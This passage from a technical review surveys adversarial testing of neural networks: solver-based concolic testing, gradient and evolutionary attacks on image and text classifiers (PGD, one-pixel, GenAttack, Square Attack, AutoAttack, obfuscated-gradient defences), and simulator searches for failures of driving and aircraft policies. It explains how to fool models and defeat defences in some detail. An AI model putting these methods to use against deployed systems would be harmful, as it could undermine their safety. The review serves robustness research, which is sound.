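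The results of such comparisons depend strongly on which changes to the image are allowed. Hong, Yu and colleagues ran DeepConcolic again in *Concolic Testing on Inference Decision Logic of Neural Network Models*, also on a 678-parameter network. DeepConcolic succeeded on 94 of 100 images when distance was measured by the number of changed pixels, but it altered the images heavily. When they measured distance by the largest change to any pixel, the images looked almost untouched, and it succeeded on one. PyCT, which could change at most eight pixels, succeeded on 39.

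Hong and colleagues also extended PyCT to small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, although theirs classified pictures of clothing. They ranked branches by the estimated influence of the units involved and solved the most influential first. On a network with one attention layer (the part that lets a Transformer combine information from different positions in its input), this method changed the label of 67 of 100 images by altering a single pixel, about as many as the 65 when PyCT solved branches in the order it met them. But successful attacks took less work, needing 164 solved constraints on average instead of 321, and 17 minutes instead of 21.

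On a network with two attention layers, ranking did worse than the simple order. Two versions of ranking succeeded on 8 and 7 of 29 images within an hour, while the simple order succeeded on 11. The most influential branches tended to have very large formulas, and PyCT could solve many small formulas in the same time.

### Why the networks stay small

The table lists PyCT's results from Yu and colleagues and from Hong and colleagues. All of them used guided choices of pixels or branches. An LSTM is a more complex kind of recurrent network.

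| Network | Task | Parameters | Most values changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | digits | 678 | 32 | 53% |
| Recurrent | digits | 2,282 | 32 | 62% |
| Convolutional | digits | 2,418 | 32 | 73% |
| LSTM | digits | 3,050 | 32 | 60% |
| Transformer, one attention layer | clothing | 8,747 | 1 | 67% |
| LSTM | film reviews | 53,301 | 8 | 0% |
| Transformer, two attention layers | clothing | 103,795 | 1 | 28% |

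These networks are tiny. A language model with a billion parameters would be nearly 10,000 times the size of the largest one here.

The number of patterns is one obstacle, which concolic testing partly avoids by following one path at a time. In practice, PyCT often runs into trouble before the number of patterns becomes a problem, because following even one path symbolically takes a lot of computation. PyCT has to carry a formula in the unknown inputs through every layer, and the formulas grow with each layer.

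The film review network, an LSTM whose input is 16,000 numbers, shows this most clearly. With one of those numbers unknown, PyCT took about 15 minutes on average to run the network once. With ten unknown, it took nearly 6 hours, and with 100, it didn't complete a run on any of seven reviews within 12 hours. The LSTM processes a review in 500 steps, each building on the one before, which probably makes its formulas grow faster. Parameter count alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since the larger Transformer did better. The solver wasn't the main cause either, since it needed only about 4 seconds per set of conditions on this network, compared with at most about 1.2 seconds on average on the digit networks.

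Transformers have a similar problem in their later layers, where Hong and colleagues found that the constraints could exceed a gigabyte. Attention also uses exponentials, which PyCT cannot treat symbolically, so PyCT substitutes their actual values. As a result, it may miss some inputs that would change the label, but it doesn't report false ones because it runs every proposed input through the real network.

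Some of the running time comes from the software. NeuroSPF translates networks into Java so that an established symbolic executor, Symbolic PathFinder, can analyse them. In *NeuroSPF* (2021), Usman, Noller and colleagues made one pixel of a digit image unknown, and the tool took 54 seconds to find a value that changed the network's classification from 8 to 9. They also ran a photograph classifier with 890,000 parameters on 100 images, which took 32 minutes in NeuroSPF and 0.1 seconds in a standard machine learning library. They caution that these times measure the overhead of running a network, and that symbolic analysis with every input unknown "will likely not scale".

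DeepConcolic's linear programs avoid the growing formulas by giving each unit its own variable, but they get larger with each layer they include. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives examples using a clothing classifier with about 155,000 parameters. Even when the linear programs covered only the first layer, ten rounds took up to 15 minutes on an ordinary solver. The ten new tests raised neuron coverage from 37.5% to 37.8%, and none was adversarial. A stricter goal involving deeper layers produced linear programs with more than 100,000 constraints, and ten rounds yielded three tests. DeepConcolic's other optimiser, which looks for a few pixels to change, ran 100 rounds in under a minute and found four adversarial examples.

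### Combining solvers with other searches

Because solvers are this slow, it makes sense to use them sparingly, as Driller does. A linear program in Berthier and colleagues' first example took perhaps a minute, while a standard library can run a small image network on one image in about a millisecond. An evolutionary search could therefore try tens of thousands of candidates in the time it takes to solve one linear program.

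DeepConcolic contains most of the parts for a hybrid like Driller. Berthier and colleagues list concolic engines, gradient-based engines and a fuzzer that mutates inputs at random, but present them as alternatives, and DeepConcolic selects an engine to suit the user's chosen goal and distance. *HyDiff* (2020), by Noller, Păsăreanu and colleagues, combines a fuzzer with symbolic execution, much as Badger does, to find inputs on which two runs of a program diverge. Its developers also demonstrated it on the robustness of neural networks. The full combination of solver and evolution has therefore been tried on networks, but most of the evidence above concerns solvers used alone.

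Symbolic reasoning can also show which regions of inputs are worth searching, without producing any inputs itself. It does this by calculating the range of outputs that a whole region could produce. Interval arithmetic can calculate this range with little computation, by passing a lowest and a highest possible value through each layer. In the two-unit network, for example, each quarter of the input square could be one such region.

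| x₁ | x₂ | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Bound on y | True lowest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | at least 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | at least −1 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | at least −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | at least −2 | −2 |

The search can skip the first quarter, where y is never negative, and should begin with the last, which has the lowest bound. Once evolution finds y = −2 at (1, 1), it can stop, because no quarter has a bound below −2. Bounds can thus prove that a search result is the minimum, as complete verification does.

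In the second quarter, the bound is −1, but y never falls below −0.5. The bound is too low because it assumes that h₁ can be 0 while h₂ is 0.5, and no input in that quarter produces both. Sun and colleagues note that analyses of this kind can be pessimistic and raise false alarms. This gap tends to grow from layer to layer, so in a deep network every region may look equally dangerous until the search has divided it into very small pieces. For images with 784 pixels, the input space has far too many such pieces to search. Bounds are therefore most useful when only a few inputs can vary. Like the solvers in this section, they require access to the network's weights.

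## Evolutionary attacks on image and text classifiers, 2014 to 2020

Most researchers who attack classifiers don't use a solver. They follow the gradient when they have access to the weights, and many have turned to evolutionary search when they don't. The evolutionary attacks below targeted networks that are small and old by current standards, so their success rates are only of historical interest, but the attacks are still useful for understanding when a gradient can be trusted.

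### The standard gradient attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from an image that the network f classifies correctly and changes it in small steps. The loss L grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y, so it serves as the harm score. Each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\right)\right).$$

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each pixel value, and the entry is positive if raising that value would raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so every value moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the range from 0 to 1. Suppose ε is 0.03, α is 0.01, and a pixel value starts at 0.50 with a gradient that stays positive. The value moves to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and then stays there. On small colour photographs,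 ε is often about 0.031, or 8 brightness levels out of 255.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes PGD as the most popular way to test robustness, because it needs little computation and often works well. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the backward pass gives the slope for every pixel value at once. Images also suit PGD because pixel values can change gradually, the projection is simple clipping, and thousands of changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

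A run can get stuck on a local peak of the loss, so attackers often repeat it from random points within the allowed distance. Madry and colleagues, who developed this form of the attack, found that runs from many random starts reached similar peaks. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), they took this as evidence that PGD is the strongest attack possible with gradients alone. They also trained networks on the images PGD found, a defence known as adversarial training.

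### Evolving images from noise

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched a much larger set of inputs, because their images did not have to resemble any photograph. The harm score was the network's confidence that an image belonged to a given class. They used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best image found so far for each class. In each round, it mutates one of these images, and the result replaces the stored image for any class on which it scores higher.

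An evolutionary algorithm took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked like static but were labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence by an MNIST classifier. Classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of mutating pixels independently, the median confidence across the classes was 22%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99%.

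Nguyen and colleagues did much better when they evolved a small formula for drawing the image instead of the pixels themselves. The formula takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, and its parts, such as sine waves and bell curves, tend to produce repetition and symmetry. The median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 generations, a quarter as many as in the pixel search. This is early evidence that the building blocks of a search can matter more than its length. The images still looked like abstract patterns, though some contained a recognisable feature of their class, such as the red stitching of a baseball.

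They also tried retraining the networks to put such images in a separate "fooling" class. Fifteen rounds of this did not make the digit network harder to fool. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88% to 12%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn by the same kind of formula into the "fooling" class. It had probably learned to spot the drawing method, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle bad inputs of another kind.

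Evolution was not essential to any of this. Following the gradient also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

### Changing one pixel

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) let the search change only one pixel of a real photograph, but by any amount. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. A CIFAR-10 image still allows about 17 billion such changes.

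The search used differential evolution, which normally makes a child by adding the scaled difference between two candidates to a third. The steps therefore shrink as the population converges. Each child competes only with its own parent, which helps keep the population varied. The main runs used 400 candidates and at most 100 generations.

| Network | Success, Kaggle images | Random search, Kaggle images | Average evaluations, Kaggle images | Success, original images |
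|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.7% | 49.7% | 16,000 | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 12,400 | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 20,000 | 31.4% |

The high success rates come from a version of CIFAR-10 hosted by Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests. That version includes blurred, rotated and otherwise altered pictures, and Su and colleagues also attacked pictures in it that the networks had already misclassified. On original, cleaner pictures that the networks classified correctly, the attack succeeded about a quarter to a third of the time, which is still striking for a single pixel but much lower than the rate in the paper's abstract.

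The advantage over random search is also hard to measure. Su and colleagues say that both methods had the same number of evaluations, yet they describe the random search as 100 tries per image. If it had only 100 tries, its success rates mostly reflect how common vulnerable pixels were.

### GenAttack and the price of estimating gradients

An attacker without the weights can still estimate the gradient by nudging each pixel value up and down and watching the output. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) calculate in *GenAttack* that for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with 268,203 input values, a full estimate takes 536,406 queries for one step. An existing attack called ZOO avoided full estimates by nudging a few values at a time, but it still needed millions of queries.

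GenAttack is a genetic algorithm that does not estimate gradients. It tries to make the network give an image a particular wrong label, which was chosen at random in the tests, while keeping every pixel value within an allowed distance of the original. The population starts as copies of the image with random noise added. Each candidate's score is the log-probability of the target label minus the log of the other labels' combined probability, and higher-scoring candidates are more likely to become parents. A child takes each pixel value from one of two parents. Random noise then alters some of the values, and clipping keeps them within the distance limit. The best candidate always survives to the next generation.

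A population of six worked well. Larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries in total. For ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues also evolved a smaller noise pattern and stretched it to fit the image, and reduced the mutations whenever progress stalled. These two changes cut the median number of queries from 97,493 to 11,081.

| Images | GenAttack success | GenAttack median queries | ZOO success | ZOO median queries |
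|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |

A gradient attack with full access to the weights succeeded on 100% of images in all three sets.

The comparison with ZOO overstates the advantage of evolutionary search. Other groups were finding ways to estimate gradients with fewer queries at the same time, and one of these methods needed 14,737 queries on the same ImageNet network with the same distance limit. GenAttack used about 25% fewer queries than that method, so most of the gap in the table is due to ZOO's inefficiency.

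### Replacing words

Gradients are less useful for attacking text than images, because a word can't change by a small amount and a reader can see every replacement. They can still help choose tokens, as in later attacks on language models, but in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) evolved whole texts without them, using a genetic algorithm.

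The attack mutates a text by picking a random word, skipping common ones such as "a" and "to", and looking up at most eight close synonyms. A language model then discards those that fit the surrounding words badly, leaving up to four. The attack tries each one on the classifier and keeps whichever most raises the probability of the wrong label. Crossover builds a child by taking each word from one of two parent texts at random. The population has 60 texts and evolves for up to 20 generations, which implies at most about 6,000 queries per text.

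The attack flipped the classification of 97% of film reviews between positive and negative, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the same mutation greedily, without a population, succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words. Both versions used the same synonyms, so the difference is fairly good evidence that the evolutionary search helped. The attack also succeeded on 70% of examples in a task where the classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences it could change in that task averaged nine words, and the greedy version failed on all of them.

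These altered texts count as classifier errors only if they keep their original meaning. In one review, the attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" and "kids" to "youngsters", and the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive. Twenty volunteers read 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. They rated the similarity of the original and altered versions at 2.23 on average, where 1 meant very similar and 4 very different. The sentiment mostly survived, but readers could see a difference, and a few of the attacks counted as successes may have made the review's meaning unclear.

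Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the training data and retrained the classifier. It learned those reviews almost perfectly but was no harder to attack.

### Hidden gradients

A defence can stop PGD without making the classifier any more robust. For example, a network might give a picture a raw score of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", which it converts to probabilities of about 88% and 12%. Multiplying all its raw scores by 100 would not change the label of any picture, so the same altered pictures would still fool it. But the probability of "dog" would fall to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to that probability, so it would also become zero, and PGD would stay where it started.

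Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. Nearly all the model's gradient entries were zero, and it appeared robust under PGD. Dividing its raw scores by a constant made the attack work.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes their gradients useless to an attacker. It describes three causes. A defence may include an operation such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. It may add randomness, which makes a single gradient misleading. Or it may run the input through so many stages of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

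Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences whose developers, presenting at a leading 2018 conference, had claimed robustness against attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially by repairing the gradient attacks, for example by replacing a step that had no slope with a smooth approximation. Adversarial training, one of the other two defences, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

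Gradient-free attacks expose the same weakness, and the attacker doesn't need to know its cause. If a defence rounds pixel values, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, but a mutation large enough to cross a rounding threshold changes the score. GenAttack succeeded on 95% of ImageNet pictures against one such defence, and its median number of queries rose only from 11,081 to 16,301. ZOO, which relies on tiny changes, succeeded on 8%. GenAttack needed more queries against a randomised defence. On CIFAR-10, it had to average 32 queries for each candidate, and it reached 70% success with a median of about 188,000 queries and a distance limit three times as large.

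An attacker with full access can do anything that a black-box attacker can. So if a black-box attack does better than a gradient-based one, Athalye and colleagues advise suspecting that the gradient is unreliable. A failed black-box attack is less informative, because these methods can also miss inputs that fool the model. In the cat and dog example, an evolutionary search would need the raw scores, because with only the rounded probabilities, nearly every candidate would rank about equally and the search would make no progress.

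### Square Attack and AutoAttack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) simplified gradient-free search further by using neither a population nor crossover. It keeps one altered image, changes a random square of it, and accepts the change if the correct label's score falls relative to the highest score among the other labels. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. The version that limits the change to each pixel value sets nearly every value to the original plus or minus ε, where ε is the limit.

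Andriushchenko and colleagues used knowledge about the target to choose the shape of the changes. Convolutional networks process an image through small square filters, and a square of altered pixels disturbs more of these than scattered pixels do. On one ImageNet network, changing the colour uniformly within each square reduced the average number of queries from 401 to 73. Starting with vertical stripes, to which such networks are unusually sensitive, rather than a random pattern cut the median from 26 queries to 11. On another network the median was 1, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the pictures.

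Against three ImageNet networks, Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of pictures and averaged between 31 and 197 queries. A more elaborate evolutionary method needed three to seven times as many queries on the same networks. GenAttack's 11,081 queries are not comparable, because it had to produce a chosen wrong label, while Square Attack could produce any wrong label. So for images, designing the changes well helped more than keeping a population of candidates.

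Croce and Hein included Square Attack in AutoAttack, a standard set of tests for new defences, because it works on a different principle from the other attacks in the set and needs little tuning. They created AutoAttack in response to years of defences that looked strong only because their developers had tested them with PGD, often with a badly chosen step size. AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD, another gradient attack called FAB, and one run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

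The improved PGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows. One version also uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the raw scores. The new loss had a larger effect than the new steps. Across 43 models, the new steps reduced average measured accuracy from 54.8% to 54.0%, and adding the new loss reduced it to 48.5%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

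### What each kind of search costs

AutoAttack uses 100 steps per run for its gradient attacks and 5,000 queries for Square Attack. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so 100 gradient steps take about as much computation as 300 queries.

Whether those steps are enough depends on the gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran PGD and Square Attack on the same four models, which used two defences already known to hide gradients. The table gives the models' accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Square Attack had one run of up to 20,000 queries.

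| Defence and images | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Logit Pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% (100 restarts) | 0.2% |
| Logit Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% (100 restarts) | 7.2% |
| Clean Logit Pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000 restarts) | 6.1% |
| Logit Squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000 restarts) | 2.6% |

On the first model, the gradient was still useful, and a single PGD run found nearly all the adversarial inputs. The two MNIST models looked mostly robust after a single run, and PGD needed thousands of restarts to show that they were not. If each restart took 100 steps, 10,000 restarts would take as much computation as 3 million queries, or 150 times Square Attack's limit. Two black-box attacks that estimate gradients from queries still left the MNIST models with between 33% and 66% accuracy, so working without the weights did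 not by itself make an attack effective.

Square Attack needs many more queries against a model that is truly robust. On an MNIST network with adversarial training, the best attack with full access to the model had reduced accuracy to 88.13%. Square Attack reduced it to 88.25%, but used 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image.

### Testing classifiers since then

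AutoAttack became a common test of robustness. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench was using it to score more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved on each model, because AutoAttack's result is only an upper bound on the model's true accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein had proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

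PGD is still widely used on its own. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as "the standard benchmark attack for evaluating adversarial defences". A robustness claim that rests on PGD alone deserves some suspicion because many earlier ones failed, and running a gradient-free attack is a fairly easy way to check it.

Researchers still use evolutionary search to attack text classifiers. The software library *TextAttack* (2020) packages the genetic word-replacement attack as a ready-made recipe that anyone can run on their own classifier. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents GAversary, a newer word-level attack, and lists the 2018 algorithm among its predecessors.

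## Finding failures of control policies in simulators

A control policy repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Its early actions affect what it observes later, so a tester has to choose a situation and let it play out, whereas an attack on a classifier changes one image and gets one answer. The input x may be a scenario, such as the starting positions and speeds of several cars, or a sequence of disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements from one moment to the next. The response f(x) is a trace, which is a record of everything that happened.

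Each test requires a simulation, and realistic simulations are slow. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single driving scenario can take a minute or more. At one minute each, the 5,000 queries that AutoAttack allows for one image would take about three and a half days. The number of possible inputs also grows exponentially with the number of steps, since ten possible disturbances at each of 50 steps allow 10⁵⁰ sequences. But the simulator records distances, speeds and falls, so harm is much easier to score than in a chatbot's reply.

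### Turning a requirement into a score

Engineers can write safety requirements in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The robustness value ρ indicates whether a trace meets or breaks a requirement and by what margin, which a true-or-false check does not measure.

For the condition that a distance d is above 2 metres, the value at time t is d_t − 2. "Always" takes the lowest value over the whole trace and "eventually" takes the highest. Similarly, "and" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. So for "the distance always stays above 2 metres",

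$$\rho = \min_t \, (d_t - 2).$$

Here are two short runs, with distances in metres.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, distance | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 | |
| Run 1, distance − 2 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Run 2, distance | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 | |
| Run 2, distance − 2 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 |

Run 1 meets the requirement by 0.3 metres and run 2 breaks it by the same amount. The harm score is −ρ, so a search that has found only safe runs can still rank run 1 above a run that never came within 5 metres.

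The score depends only on the worst moment, so a car that follows a cyclist at 2.3 metres for a minute scores the same as one that passes once at 2.3 metres. If "and" joins a requirement in metres to one in seconds, the choice of units can also determine which requirement the search targets.

### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues had no such score to guide their search for humanoid falls. One standard gradient-free search, the cross-entropy method, repeatedly fits a probability distribution to the worst cases found so far and samples from it. The team estimates that this method would have needed well over 300,000 episodes to find enough falls to learn from.

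Instead, they used earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. During training, they recorded the starting conditions of each episode, the stage of training, and whether the agent failed. They then trained a neural network on these records to predict failure. To test the finished agent, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

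They also tried a simpler method, which restarted the finished agent from every condition that had caused a failure during training. The table gives the median number of episodes before the first failure, across five agents per task. The driving task used a racing simulator in which the input was the shape of the track and any collision with a wall was a failure.

| Task | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Failure predictor |
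|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | no usable failures | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

In the median case, the predictor needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing on driving and 3,100 times fewer on the humanoid. It reduced the time by a smaller factor. Random testing of the humanoid took 77 hours on average to find a fall, while the predictor took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training.

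Old failures were useful seeds for most of the humanoids, but one agent had learned to handle all of them and still fell from other positions. The predictor did better because it could generalise to new positions. The predictor depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures, so it could miss a flaw that appears only late in training. The method doesn't use the agent's gradients, but it isn't an evolutionary method.

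### Looking for the likeliest failure

A tester who controls the traffic can nearly always cause a crash, for example by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. The tester learns little about the policy from such a crash. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore look for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. The search requires a model of how probable each disturbance is.

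The search maximises a total reward, to which each step adds the logarithm of the probability of its disturbance. A simulation that ends in a failure earns a large bonus, and one that doesn't loses points according to how far it was from failing. The search therefore looks for any failure first and then for a more likely one. Suppose one crash requires a rare disturbance with probability 0.001 and four common ones with probability 0.5 each, while another requires five disturbances with probability 0.2 each. The first sequence has a probability of about 0.00006 and the second 0.00032, so the second earns the higher reward.

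Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences and runs more simulations on the branches that have scored well, but occasionally tries the others. The search could not access the prototype's internal state, so it controlled only the simulator's random numbers and returned to an earlier point by replaying them.

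The search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulations for each. In 18 encounters, it found a simulation in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The encounters started from positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision, so this isn't an accident rate. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond, so a pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first flew in the opposite direction to the instruction. Pilots don't normally do this, so even the most likely failure that a search finds can be very unlikely.

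The same method can compare two systems if the search is rewarded for finding failures that occur in one but not the other. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to driving and replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which disturbances to choose. The new search found more likely failures than tree search, and found them more efficiently.

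### Scenarios written as programs

*Scenic* (2020) describes a language for writing scenarios as short programs. A program lists the objects in a scene, the constraints on them, and the probability distribution of anything that can vary. One example recreates a real accident in which a self-driving car going straight collided with a car turning left, after stopped traffic blocked both drivers' view. The program places the cars in their lanes but lets their exact positions vary, so one stopped car can be anywhere from 5 to 8 metres behind another.

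*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced a toolkit of the same name that draws scenarios from such a program, simulates them and computes the robustness value of each trace. Some of its samplers don't use the results, including random sampling and the Halton sequence, which spreads its points evenly. Others, including the cross-entropy method, use the results to choose the next scenario.

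In one test, a car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones, using a neural network to estimate its distance from the cones. The search could vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the speed and reaction time of the tested car. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. An engineer would probably not have recognised this weakness so easily from the results of a pixel attack.

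*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applies the toolkit to an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. The researchers found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the line or left the runway. They identified separate causes, confirmed them with further tests, and eliminated several by retraining the network.

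To measure how much the search method matters, Viswanadha and colleagues ran seven driving scenarios for 30 minutes each with different samplers. They counted a failure whenever the tested car came within 5 metres of another vehicle. The cross-entropy sampler found the most failures. A new sampler, which uses some of its tests on parts of the range it has rarely tried, found slightly fewer but more varied failures. Both found more than the Halton sequence.

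They also tried to make the car come too close to each of five other vehicles in one simulation. The new sampler produced all five violations when the score counted each vehicle separately and ranked them by priority. The cross-entropy sampler found no failures when only a simulation with all five violations counted as one. Both the sampler and the scoring differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring, but it fits the general rule that a search needs partial credit.

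VerifAI combines structured inputs with gradient-free search, and some of the systems it tested contained neural networks. It differs from symbolic seeding with evolution in two ways. A Scenic program defines the allowed inputs for the whole search rather than just supplying starting points, and the cross-entropy method has no mutation or crossover, although, like evolution, it concentrates on whatever has worked. The comparison of samplers used the same Scenic programs throughout, so it does not measure what the programs contribute. Viswanadha and colleagues also do not describe the driver in that comparison as a learned policy.

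### Starting from a run that succeeds

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) comes closer to the full combination. It tests agents that had learned to play the video game Super Mario Bros. The method starts with a depth-first search, which tries one action after another, backs up whenever Mario dies, and stops when it completes the level. The successful sequence of actions is the reference run. The boundary states are the points on this run where the search had to back up because a wrong move is fatal.

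Actions can have random results, so the search repeats each action. If the rarest result has a probability of 0.1, the search needs about 22 repetitions (log(0.1)/log(0.9)) to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

Tappler and colleagues tested an agent's safety by replaying the reference run up to a boundary state and letting the agent play the next 40 steps. The reference run survived from the same point, so any death was probably avoidable. An agent with a large set of moves died in about 38% of these tests, and one that could only run or jump to the right died in 10%. Tests that started slightly before or after the boundary states revealed further failures.

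A genetic algorithm then takes the reference run as its only seed. Over 50 generations of 50 runs, it inserts, removes, changes and appends actions, and sometimes joins the start of one run to the end of another. Its fitness function rewards progress through the level, speed and visits to new states, so the algorithm searches for varied ways to play well. The resulting runs serve as a standard of comparison and as starting points for testing the agent's performance. Because the fitness does not depend on the agent's behaviour, it cannot guide the search towards the agent's failures.

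This method therefore tests a learned policy with a structured seed followed by evolution, but it does not use evolution to search for the policy's worst inputs. The backtracking search found the safety failures. Tappler and colleagues did not run the genetic algorithm from a random start either, so how much the seed helped is unknown. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the backtracking search can take a lot of computation on hard tasks and may not find any boundary states.

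Other researchers have used evolutionary search to look directly for a policy's failures. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a genetic algorithm by Zolfagharian and colleagues that searches for faulty episodes using the agent's training data. Haq and colleagues reduced the computation needed for a similar search by replacing some simulations with fast approximate models. Combining a fitness function that targets failures with the boundary states of Tappler and colleagues seems a natural next step.

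### Recent tests of driving systems

*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) splits the search for crashes into two stages. A genetic algorithm first looks for scenarios with many conflicts, which in traffic research usually means situations where road users will collide unless someone reacts. The scenario with the most conflicts becomes the seed for a second search, which mutates it around those conflicts to turn them into collisions. Random restarts keep the scenarios varied, and the method records only collisions that the tested car caused. Conflicts are presumably much more common than collisions, so they can guide the search before it has found a crash. The two stages resemble those of the software hybrids, except that the seed comes from evolution rather than symbolic reasoning.

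Recent methods are hard to rank because researchers test different driving systems in different simulators. *Drivora* (2026) offers a common platform with 12 driving systems but leaves a broad comparison of testing techniques to future work.

### Whether simulated failures are real

A search for the worst result may find the simulator's own errors instead of flaws in the policy. Unrealistic scenarios are a related problem, and the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still lists obtaining realistic scenarios that challenge the system as a key difficulty.

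The most direct reply is to repeat the tests physically. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detailed simulation of a test track in California. A car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, turned right while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. They drew 1,294 scenarios from a Scenic program, and 2% broke this requirement. They then ran seven scenarios on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

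| Result in simulation | Closest distance in simulation (metres) | Closest distance in each track run (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
| Unsafe | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 |
| Marginally safe | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| Marginally safe | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 |
| Marginally safe | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 |
| Safe | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
| Safe | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

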